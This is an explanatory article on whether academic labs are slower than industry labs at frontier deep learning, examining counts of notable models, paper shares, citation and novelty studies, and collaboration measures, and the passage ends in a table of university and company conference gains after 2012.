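# Are academic labs slower than industry labs at frontier deep learning? What the comparison shows

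## What is being compared, and four meanings of "slower"

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is used in chatbots, machine translation, image recognition and protein structure prediction. Universities did most of the early work, but since the mid-2010s most of the headline results have come from companies. People often take this as evidence that university research is slow or inefficient. That inference combines several separate claims and assumes that universities and companies are more distinct than they are in this field.

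### Models, training and benchmarks

A deep-learning model is a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These numbers start out random, so the model's first answers are useless. During training, a computer runs an example through the model (such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text with the next word missing), measures how far the answer is from the right one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for the other examples, often many billions of them.

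Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is the usual measure of how large a project the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, uses the example of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to compute the model's answer and four to work out the corrections. The total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A second estimate, based on 1.72 million hours of work by specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) running at 40% of their top speed, gives 7.7 × 10²³. A single chip would have needed about 196 years.

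A benchmark is a fixed test, with known answers and a scoring rule, that lets different research groups compare their models. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark once it has a hundred citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A frontier result beats everything published before it on a task the field cares about, usually on a benchmark of this kind. In Epoch AI's database, "frontier model" instead means a model that ranked near the top in training compute when it came out, whatever its score. The overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) sets the cut-off at the top ten, while the guide to the database's fields sets it at the top five.

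Many results first appear as preprints, papers posted publicly before peer review. Formal publication, which in AI usually means a paper at one of the large annual conferences, can trail by months or years, as Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) note in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. Companies also announce results in their own reports, often on the day a product comes out, and they decide what to leave out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. The date on a company result is the date the company chose to announce it, which may be well after the team finished. A university group usually has less reason to wait, since academic credit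 goes to whoever publishes first.

### Who counts as academic

An academic group here is a research team whose authors work at universities or public research institutes. An industry lab is a research team that a company employs, and a collaboration is a team with authors from both sectors. Sources set different thresholds for collaboration. Epoch AI requires at least 30% of the authors to come from each sector, which excludes a paper with nine university authors and one company author. Maganur and Kejriwal, who sorted about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, required only one affiliation from each sector, so the same paper would count as "mixed".

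Anyone comparing industry papers with academic papers first has to decide how to count those with both company and university authors, and the choice matters a good deal. Among the 2025 preprints, Maganur and Kejriwal found 18,335 from universities alone, 7,441 mixed and 2,594 from companies alone, with another 16,462 that they could not classify. Among those they could classify, about three in four preprints with a company author also had a university author.

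Institutions that are neither universities nor companies, such as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, are harder to classify. Stanford HAI keeps non-profits and government institutions in categories of their own. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on software that handles human language, groups non-profits with universities as "non-industry". In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), the economists Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They count everyone whose main job is outside a college or university as working in industry, which would include an Allen Institute researcher. Percentages from these works can't be compared without checking the definitions.

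Individual researchers can also have ties to both academia and industry. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research lab, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to run AI at Google Cloud. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) used the code "DUAL" for researchers with a post in each. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first or last author listed both kinds of employer in 1,277 of 29,131 collaborative papers. It counted these authors as academics, and its findings held when those papers were excluded.

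That is only about 4%, but the figure covers just the lead authors who listed both affiliations. It misses professors who consult for a company and sign as professors. Akcigit and colleagues found that from about 2017 a growing share of academic AI researchers' income came from second jobs, and their figures understate the practice because most consulting fees never enter the payroll records they used. Affiliations also don't show company grants to university authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022.

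Student internships make some papers hard to classify as academic or industry work. A doctoral student may spend a summer at a company, run experiments on its computers under one of its researchers, and publish the result under the university's name, the company's, or both. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Liang and colleagues found that papers with a university first author and a company last author were among the fastest-growing kinds of collaboration up to 2020. Internships would produce that pattern, but so could ordinary joint projects.

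Universities also trained most of the scientists in company labs, as Liang and colleagues point out. In 2011 new AI PhDs were as likely to choose academia as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to companies, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). So when a company team gets a result first, universities have paid for part of its scientists' training. University groups in turn build on companies' free software and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

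### How the lead changed hands

Around 2012 universities led the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov at the University of Toronto had published an efficient way to train deep networks in 2006, and Fei-Fei Li had introduced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that groups could compete on. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, also came from Toronto. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) recounts that the early software toolkits for deep learning, Theano and Caffe, were university projects. By Klyman and colleagues' count, academia produced more notable models each year than any other sector until 2014. A notable model is one that Epoch AI lists as notable in its database, using stated criteria such as citations or record performance.

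In 2013 Google bought a start-up from Hinton's lab, and Hinton and two graduate students joined Google. Google and Facebook built TensorFlow and PyTorch, which replaced the universities' toolkits, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design used in today's language models. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that 68% of US-based AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The true figure is probably lower, because their "industry" includes non-profit staff and anyone who once published mainly on AI and now has any job outside a university. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, but its share of notable models kept growing, and in 2025 companies produced 87 and academia one. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe universities' remaining role as ingenuity under constraint. They say academics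 often responded to scarce resources with ideas that later scaled, while companies can now build at a size that few universities can match.

### Four questions in one word

Someone who calls university research slower may mean that companies reach frontier results first, that there is a long lag between one group's result and another group's matching result, that universities produce less, or that they produce less per unit of input, which is research efficiency. Efficiency can be measured only after choosing the input, which could be people, money or compute. Only the first two meanings are about time, so a group could have low output and low efficiency without ever being late.

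The answers can differ because they depend on different things. We can know which group finished first without knowing whether it led by a week or five years. Catching up is also easier than leading, because the later group knows the result is possible and often has the earlier group's method, sometimes its code. A short lag therefore does not show that the later group would have got there alone. Sometimes there is no lag to measure because the other side has turned to different problems.

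A researcher's measured output depends on whether one counts papers or patents. Akcigit and colleagues found that when a researcher moves permanently from a university to a company, papers per year fall by 65% on average and patents per year rise by 530%.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A company lab and a university group made up mostly of doctoral students each spend a year on speech transcription software. The company lab sets a record on the standard benchmark in March, and the university group reaches the same score in July.

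| | Company lab | University group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 30 |
| GPU-hours used in the year | 400,000 | 24,000 |
| Reached the record score | March | July |
| Papers in the year | 8 | 12 |
| Papers per person | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPU-hours per paper | 50,000 | 2,000 |

The company lab was first by four months, a short lag by the standards of most sciences. The university group produced more papers in total and 25 times as many per GPU-hour, but the company lab produced twice as many per person. The university group matched a record score that year but set none.

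Each kind of evidence is relevant to some of these questions and barely relevant to others. Counts of models and papers measure output. They would measure who was first only if the list were limited to frontier results, and Epoch AI's list of notable models is broader than that. A model can also qualify through more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, historical importance or a high training cost, so a large enough budget is sufficient by itself. The cost threshold is at least $1 million and rises as the most expensive models become more expensive. Citation studies weight output by the attention other researchers paid to it and don't measure timing. Surveys of computing power, money and staff provide the denominator for efficiency. Theories of how teams and incentives work give reasons to expect one sort of organisation to be more efficient than another, but that prediction has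 to be tested by measurement.

The direct evidence on who was first, and on the lag, is publication dates, which are imprecise. Epoch AI's date for a model may be the date of publication, announcement or release. When Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the fifteenth, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which can be six months off. The origins of the components in today's systems are evidence of who had the ideas first, which may not be the group that first built the finished system. Protein structure prediction, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold transformed, comes closest to a fair race, because a regular contest set academic groups and a company the same problems at the same time. The contest is good evidence on who was first and on the lag, for one problem. It gives only probabilistic evidence about output or efficiency across deep learning, since the less efficient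 side will sometimes win a race.

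## Counts of notable models and papers

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025 in a snapshot of Epoch AI's database dated 12 February 2026. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities one (1.1%), collaborations five, and other kinds of organisation two.

### Notable models since 2003

Stanford HAI's chart of notable models by sector starts in 2003, so it covers the last years of academia's lead, which ended in 2014. Its early data are thin. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the database's rules, describes coverage before 2010 as quite sparse, with only 215 models of any kind, most of which staff found in textbooks and literature reviews. Academia's lead in those years is therefore among models that later writers thought worth mentioning.

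For recent years, we can compare the first counts that Stanford HAI published a few months after each year ended. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* counted 32 models from industry and three from academia for 2022. The counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, respectively.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Collaborations | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
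| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 | 89 |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 61 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 95 |

The academic count was 3 in 2022, 15 in 2023, 0 in 2024 and 1 in 2025. Universities are unlikely to have become five times as productive in 2023 and then stopped, so much of the change probably comes from how Epoch AI found and sorted models. But even in 2023, the best of these years for universities, companies produced more than three times as many notable models. Including collaborations, universities had a substantial part in 36 of 89 models in 2023 (40%), but only 6 of 95 in 2025.

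Academia's share was also low in a separate list of 2023 models. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs project tracks foundation models, which are very large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the project recorded 149 of them that year: 108 from industry, 28 from academia, nine from collaborations and four from governments. Academia's share was 19%, compared with 17% of notable models.

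### A few companies

"Industry" in these counts means a small number of firms. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI produced 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Fifteen companies account for about 80 of the year's models, and most firms that do AI research produced none. The counts in effect compare all universities with a handful of exceptionally rich laboratories, so they are poor evidence of how research differs between an ordinary company and an ordinary university.

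From 2014 to 2025, Google, including DeepMind, had the most notable models with 191, followed by Meta with 86, OpenAI with 59 and Microsoft with 42. Stanford and Tsinghua led the universities with 26 each, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 25. The nine universities among the top twenty organisations had 169 credits in total, fewer than Google alone. The order among companies can change fast. Meta ranked second over the whole period but had three notable models in 2025, one fewer than Tsinghua.

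### Papers

Academia leads industry in the number of papers. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024 in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Academia produced 68.1% of those with a known affiliation, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and non-profits 4.6%. Akcigit and colleagues' figure for industry is much higher, at 32%, partly because they studied researchers in the United States and defined industry more broadly. Stanford HAI's figure for industry in the United States is about a quarter.

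The 68.1% figure also needs some caution. A year earlier, Stanford HAI used the same catalogue to put academia's share of 2023 papers at 84.9%, and a real fall of 17 percentage points in one year would be very surprising. Over the same year, the share of papers with no known country rose from about 21% to 39%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the catalogue's records. The sector percentages leave out papers with unknown affiliations, so if affiliations went missing more often for university papers than for others, academia's share would fall even if universities were writing the same proportion of papers. On either figure, universities write at least two-thirds of the papers with known affiliations.

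A raw count gives a minor workshop paper the same weight as the paper that introduced the transformer. Counting only the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year reduces this problem. Stanford HAI found that in 2023 universities alone wrote 42 of them, companies alone seven, and universities and companies together 25. Other combinations, such as a university with a government institute, wrote most of the rest. Companies alone had written 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, and according to the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report, they wrote six in 2024. The share of most-cited papers written by companies alone shrank while companies' share of notable models grew.

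Stanford HAI's explanation is that many company labs now publish less often or disclose less when they do. The lists will also change as citations accumulate. Companies took part in more of these papers than the figure of six suggests. Stanford HAI credits Google with seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft with five, so at least one of those was joint work with researchers from other sectors, and probably several were.

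### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI adds a model to its database if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone actually trained it. Staff then mark the model as notable if it meets at least one criterion, such as citations, record performance or training cost. They may also mark others that they judge equally notable. By November 2026 they had marked 1,128 of 3,731 models, or 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields.

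These rules leave out a good deal of research. For example, Epoch AI excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper on how performance in board games changes with model size and compute, because its models were small, it did not attempt a record and few papers had cited it. Epoch AI also excludes a historically important theoretical work on learning machines because it involved no model training. University groups can do both kinds of work without much money, but such work doesn't add to academia's total.

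The criteria have also changed since 2024, when Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no rule about cost. The current threshold is 5,000, and a model can now qualify on cost alone. The overview page, *AI Models*, still lists the old citation threshold alongside the new cost rule, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, does not record the change. Citations are the most natural way for a university model to qualify, and that now takes five times as many, while companies can also qualify through spending.

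The counts also depend on judgement, especially for recent models. Our World in Data, a website that charts global statistics, publishes the same counts. Its *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) quotes Epoch AI as explaining that the criteria are harder to assess for models from 2020 onwards, so staff "fall back to a subjective selection". That wording belongs to an older version of the rules, but the difficulty remains, because no one can know in 2025 which of that year's papers will prove historically significant.

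### How a cost rule can move the academic share

Suppose universities and companies each train 200 models in a year, and 10 from each sector set a record on a recognised benchmark. If only record-setting models count as notable, academia produced 10 of the 20 notable models, or 50%.

If models can also qualify as notable by costing more than a threshold, 40 company models qualify without setting a record, and no university model does. Academia then has 10 of 60 notable models, or 17%. The next year, companies double their spending and 80 of their models qualify through cost alone, while each sector again sets ten records. Academia's share falls to 10 of 100, compared with 50% without the cost rule, even though the two sectors are level throughout on records, the example's only measure of scientific merit.

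The cost threshold for a notable model is $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is higher. Stanford HAI estimated that the compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. When GPT-4 was the most expensive model, a university project costing $1.5 million would have been notable for its cost. After Gemini Ultra, the threshold rose to about $1.9 million, and the same project would have had to meet another criterion. The criterion of a million monthly users also favours companies, since few universities have a product or the servers to run one. Even the state-of-the-art criterion depends on money wherever larger models score better.

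It is hard to tell how much the cost rule affects the counts. Epoch AI records an estimated dollar cost for only 225 of its 3,731 models, so staff may apply the rule less often than its wording allows, although they don't need an exact figure for a model that plainly cost tens of millions. Counts from before the rule existed are a better check. Epoch AI's 2024 guide has no cost criterion, and companies were already well ahead in the counts for 2022 and 2023, so the rule did not create the gap, though it may have widened it since then.

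### Universities inside the industry column

Stanford HAI's chart of notable models by organisation seems to contradict its chart by sector. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four models, the University of Illinois with three, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University and a research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong with one each. Universities therefore have nine credits, but the sector chart shows only one academic model that year. For 2024, the sector chart shows no academic models, yet Stanford HAI credits MIT and the University of California, Berkeley with two each.

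The two charts treat joint work differently. Epoch AI lists every organisation that helped create a model, and the chart by organisation gives each one full credit. The chart by sector counts each model once, using Epoch AI's 30% rule to decide whether it is a collaboration. If a model's paper has 40 company authors and 10 from Tsinghua, Tsinghua gets credit in the chart by organisation, but the chart by sector counts the model as industry because only 20% of the authors are academic.

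The 2025 totals fit this explanation. The one academic model and five collaborations make six models, but universities have nine credits. Either some models had more than one university behind them or some university credits belong to models in the industry column, and probably both are true.

"One academic model" therefore means that universities led one notable model without a large company contingent, though university researchers may have contributed to others. Their contribution is particularly easy to miss on a large company team, because a professor and three students are 40% of a team of ten but 2% of a team of two hundred.

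### Late recognition and later revisions

Epoch AI still adds models from past years and sometimes removes models. Its staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser-known models can take months. They look for new models in news reports, releases from the leading labs and benchmarks. Their coverage is best for language and vision, so a university's record result in a specialised field is easier to miss than a product launch.

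A company's spending can often be estimated when its model comes out, while a paper may need years to collect 5,000 citations. Stanford HAI cautioned that the zero for academia in 2024 meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any notable academic models, and that papers introducing important designs may take years to become prominent.

The table below gives the number of notable models from all sectors for each year, as reported in two successive editions of the AI Index. The earlier edition uses Epoch AI data from 17 March 2025, and the later one uses Epoch AI data from 12 February 2026.

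| Year of model | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

In eleven months the total for 2024 rose from 61 to 98. Most of the apparent drop from 105 to 61 was a delay in recording, but the 2025 edition had treated it as a real decline and suggested possible causes, including larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. The 2026 edition makes a similar comparison when it describes 2025 as having fewer notable models than 2024, using a first count of 95 for 2025 and a revised count of 98 for 2024.

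The totals for 2016 to 2020 fell, most sharply for 2018. The stricter citation rule is a likely cause. A paper from 2018 has had time to pass 1,000 citations but may never reach 5,000. Running totals for individual organisations, which should only grow, also lost models. Berkeley's total went from 22 to 20. Google had 187 models by the end of 2024 and added 12 in 2025, but its new total was 191 instead of 199.

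So far there is little sign that late recognition is hiding many academic models. If it were, the universities' totals should rise as the database fills in. Seven universities are among the leading organisations in both editions: Stanford, Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Washington, Oxford and MIT. Their combined credits rose from 140 to 148, but four of the extra eight are for Tsinghua's models from 2025. Revisions to earlier years therefore added about four credits, while the total number of notable models from 2014 to 2024 grew by 35. The universities' credits stayed at about 20 per hundred models. The University of Washington gained four, but other universities gained little or nothing. However, eleven months is a short time for papers to gather citations, and the stricter threshold makes it harder for papers recognised late to qualify.

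Figures also vary between versions of one edition. The full 2026 report gives 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while its online summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. Differences of that size are too small to change the finding that companies dominate, but academia's count is so low that reclassifying a handful of models could increase it several-fold.

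Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, last updated on 26 November 2026, marks 2026 as incomplete. The 2024 total grew by more than half after it was first published, and university models tend to be the slowest to qualify as notable, so the 2026 split between sectors would be weak evidence about universities.

### Which questions the counts can answer

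Companies produce far more large, widely used or record-setting models, while universities produce far more papers, including more of the most-cited ones. Neither the cost rule nor late recognition is likely to reverse companies' lead in models. Even if all five collaborations in 2025 were added to academia's total, companies would still lead by 87 models to six.

The counts are a poor guide to research efficiency because, under the cost rule, spending more can make a model count as notable. Suppose one group spends $500,000 to reach a good but not record-breaking result, and another spends $5 million to reach the same result. The second group was more wasteful, but it might be the only one credited with a notable model. If we then divided the number of notable models by money or compute, the extra spending would raise both the numerator and the denominator.

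The counts of notable models are almost no use for measuring how far universities lag behind companies. A university group that matches a company's record four months later does not have a state-of-the-art result, so Epoch AI will usually have no reason to mark its model as notable. The count for 2025 could be 87 to one whether universities were a month or five years behind. Studies that separate state-of-the-art models by type of team are a better source on who was first.

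## Citation studies of academic and industry papers

The fullest comparison of papers by type of team is the study by Liang and colleagues. It covers papers from 1995 to 2020, mostly before large language models, and its main citation result concerns papers from 2015, two years before the transformer. Newer studies have tested parts of the study on later papers and with other measures.

Liang and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, to collect papers from about fifty AI conferences in computer vision, language processing, machine learning, data mining and robotics. They counted a paper as a collaboration if it had at least one author from each sector.

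### Highly cited papers

Liang and colleagues call a paper highly cited if its citations over five years put it in the top 10% of AI papers from its year. Industry papers from 2015 were 74% more likely to be highly cited than academic ones, and collaborations between the two were the most likely. The same order held in all five subfields.

These are rates, and universities write so many more papers that they can have a lower rate and still lead in the number of most-cited papers.

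The rate of highly cited papers also depends on what each side chooses to publish. Suppose a university group and a company lab each get ten results in a year, and one result from each will become highly cited. The university group publishes all ten because its doctoral students need papers. The company lab publishes only the five it thinks best, including the one that will become highly cited. The company's rate is then 20% and the university's 10%, although their research was equally good. Researchers also cite papers for tools they use. Thousands cite the paper on Meta's PyTorch because they use the software, and those citations are good evidence of Meta's contribution to the field but little evidence of how efficiently it does research.

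*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* sorts about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences by funder instead of employer. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. The study's percentages of highly cited papers in these groups (12%, 4% and 2%) are misleading because each is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funders. Adding papers of the same quality raises the index less than proportionally, so the industry-funded group's percentage is higher partly because the group is smaller.

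The medians don't have this problem, but company employees often have no outside grant to acknowledge, so some company papers probably ended up in the unfunded group. Funding is also a weak predictor of any single paper's citations. The correlation was 0.133, so funding explains less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% given in the study.

### Record-setting models

Liang and colleagues also counted state-of-the-art models, using a list of 173 notable language and vision models compiled by researchers at Epoch AI. For 2022, they found 25 models from industry teams and two from academic teams. Stanford HAI's first count for 2022 gave a similar ratio. The Liang count does not independently confirm the counts of notable models, because it uses an earlier list related to the database behind them.

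According to the study's results section, every model on the list had at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance among researchers, record performance and use in large projects, but according to the methods section, any one of these was enough. The methods section is probably right, because the list dates from 2022 and hardly any model released that year could have had 1,000 citations by then. Some of the 27 models may therefore never have set a record. The count is the study's only evidence on who reached frontier results first, and it is imprecise, but the margin of 25 to two is wide enough to allow for many errors.

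### Disruption

The disruption index measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on or together with that work. Suppose ten later papers cite paper A. If seven cite none of A's references and three cite at least one, the score is (7 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.4. In the original version of the index, papers that cite A's references but not A also count in the denominator, so ten such papers would lower the score to 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. A high score suggests that A replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that A added to it.

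Industry papers scored 42% higher for disruption than academic papers on average, even though small teams are usually more disruptive across science and industry teams tend to be larger. But average scores on this index are often close to zero, so the absolute difference could be small. A rise from 0.010 to 0.0142, for example, would also be 42%. The statistical support is also weaker than the study states, because the reported test statistic of 2.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, not one below 0.001. Software may explain part of the difference, because researchers who use a new tool usually cite it without citing the tools it replaced, which gives papers about tools a high score.

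### Novelty

Liang and colleagues measured novelty from reference lists. For each pair of journals or conferences that a paper cites, they compared how often papers cite both with how often papers would cite both if citations were shuffled at random. The z-score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the expected spread. If papers would cite two language conferences together 40 times by chance, with a spread of 10, but actually do so 240 times, the z-score is 20. If papers would cite a language conference and a radiology journal together 40 times by chance, with the same spread, but actually do so 10 times, the z-score is −3.

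Conventionality is the median z-score of a paper's pairs. Atypicality is based on the most unusual tenth of the pairs. A paper can be both conventional and atypical if most of its references are standard and a few are surprising.

In 2020 the median atypicality of academic papers was 2.8 times that of industry papers. This ratio is hard to interpret because atypicality is measured in z-scores, which can be zero or negative. The test reported with it compares averages, not medians.

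A reference list is a rough guide to whether an idea is new. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, cites mostly work on translation and neural networks, so it would probably score as conventional. A paper that applies a standard neural network to chest X-rays could score as highly atypical. One of the most atypical papers that Liang and colleagues mention is about chest X-rays and combines neural networks with Bayesian statistics. Universities have medical schools, physics departments and linguists, so we would expect their AI papers to have more varied reference lists whether or not their methods were more original.

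### What remains after controls

Academic and industry teams differ in size, seniority and subfield, and any of these could affect citations and novelty. Liang and colleagues used mixed-effects regression to separate these effects. It predicts each paper's result from a common baseline, an adjustment for each measured characteristic (such as the number of authors) and an offset for each group the paper belongs to. The offset for team type is the difference associated with team type that the other characteristics don't explain. The citation model covers 149,303 papers and predicts the logarithm of citations after three years. The novelty model covers 204,786 papers. The full versions control for team size, the authors' average career length and h-index (a measure of their past citations), year and subfield.

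| Offset for team type | Academic | Industry | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, no controls | −0.225 | 0.038 | 0.263 |
| Citations, all controls | −0.170 | 0.014 | 0.156 |
| Novelty, no controls | 10.5 | −15.6 | 5.1 |
| Novelty, all controls | 9.5 | −11.5 | 2.0 |

If the logarithms are natural, industry papers got about 30% more citations than academic papers before the controls and about 20% more after them. Collaborations' advantage over academic papers fell from about 63% to 39%. The controls explain roughly a third of each gap. Liang and colleagues write at one point that the collaborations' advantage "goes away" after controls, but in their table it only shrinks.

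Their text and table also disagree about novelty. The text ranks collaborations first before any controls, but the table ranks academic teams first in every version of the model. This mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion. The claim that collaborations behave like industry teams is a more important problem, because after all controls the collaborations' novelty offset is 2.0, closer to that of academic teams (9.5) than industry teams (−11.5).

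The offset varies more by subfield than by employer. It is 24 for robotics and −22 for language processing, a gap about twice as large as the one between academic and industry teams. Much of the measure therefore reflects the citation habits of each subfield.

*Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) tested the novelty result with a measure that does not depend on references. The researchers used software to find the methods, tools, datasets and performance metrics named in papers from three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. A language model then estimated how far apart in meaning each pair of terms was. A paper's novelty score is the share of its pairs among the most distant 10%.

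The average novelty score was 0.101 for academic papers and 0.099 for industry papers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after controls. Academic papers still had 23% higher odds of being among the most novel tenth, though only at a lenient significance level (p < 0.1). If 10 in 100 industry papers were in that group, about 12 in 100 academic papers would be. Zhao and colleagues had no expert judgements to check their scores against, so their measure may miss originality too. But if universities had a large advantage in novelty, it should have appeared under both of these very different methods, and it appeared only under the one based on reference lists.

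### Whom each sector cites

Liang and colleagues describe an "industry bubble", in which industry teams cite other industry teams more than expected, while academic teams cite more broadly. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) applied the same measure to the references of 17,783 language-processing papers and also found that industry favoured its own work more than academia did.

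The measure compares each sector's citations with the average for all papers, which makes the smaller sector look more inward-looking. Suppose academic papers contain 90% of all references and industry papers 10%, leaving collaborations aside. Academic papers direct 20% of their references to industry work, and industry papers direct 40%. Overall, 22% of references go to industry work. Industry papers are 18 points above average in citing industry and 18 points below average in citing academic work, for a total of 36. Academic papers are two points from the average on each count, for a total of four. The sectors differ from each other by 20 points, but industry looks nine times as inward-looking because its papers contain one-ninth as many references.

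*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* compares each funding group's citations with the average across groups. Industry-funded papers cited their own group about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funders or none favoured their own groups more strongly. The evidence that industry-funded papers form a citation bubble is therefore weak.

The raw shares of references are more informative. In the language-processing papers that Zhao and colleagues studied, academic, industry and collaborative papers all took more than half of their references from academic work throughout the period. Industry's share of references began to rise in 2013, and collaborative work eventually made up about 30%. In 2022, company researchers were still building mainly on university research, though less than they had a decade earlier.

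### How often they work together

The rate of collaboration varies by venue. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, read affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Of these papers, 1,919, or 9%, had both company and university authors, compared with 21% at the three language-processing conferences. The share at AAAI and IJCAI was flat until 2017, rose until about 2020 or 2021 and then declined. Universities led most of the collaborations at these two conferences.

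Maganur and Kejriwal asked whether academic and industry researchers collaborate more or less often than expected by chance. Their index divides the actual share of mixed papers by the share that would result from assigning authors to papers at random, keeping team sizes the same. Suppose 70% of authors are academic and 30% work in industry, roughly the proportions their data imply. A random team of five would then have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being entirely academic and a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of being entirely from industry, so about 83% of such teams would be mixed. If the actual share is 25%, the index is 0.25 ÷ 0.83, or 0.30.

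From 2021 to 2025 the monthly index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37. The range was 0.33 to 0.47 when Maganur and Kejriwal included estimates of the sector for papers with unknown affiliations. The index showed no upward trend in machine learning or language processing, but it rose slightly in research on how people use computers.

Researchers mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so collaboration between two universities would also fall well below the level expected under random assignment. The index shows that employers affect who works with whom, but not that the boundary between companies and universities is unusually hard to cross. Most of the classifiable preprints from companies also have a university author. A smaller share of university preprints have a company author, because universities have far more researchers.

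Liang and colleagues found that, among papers written jointly by university and company researchers, those with company researchers as both first and last authors were the most likely to be highly cited. Papers with university researchers in both positions were less likely to be highly cited and had more unusual reference lists.

### Universities that lost ground after 2012

The averages for all universities hide large differences between them. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined which institutions gained and lost at leading conferences after AlexNet's success in 2012. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered topics such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less.

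Company participation in AI might have grown after 2012 anyway, so comparing the years before and after could be misleading. Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the deep-learning boom. The method finds trends in the 47 other conferences, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and uses this to project the AI conference forward. For example, if an AI conference had always gained two company papers for each one gained elsewhere, and the other conferences gain 10 after 2012, the projection for the AI conference is 20. If it actually gains 60, the estimated effect of deep learning is the extra 40.

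The table gives the estimated effect in papers per conference per year. The first column of figures counts every paper with at least one author from the group. The second divides credit for each paper among its authors.

| Group | Any author | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
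| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

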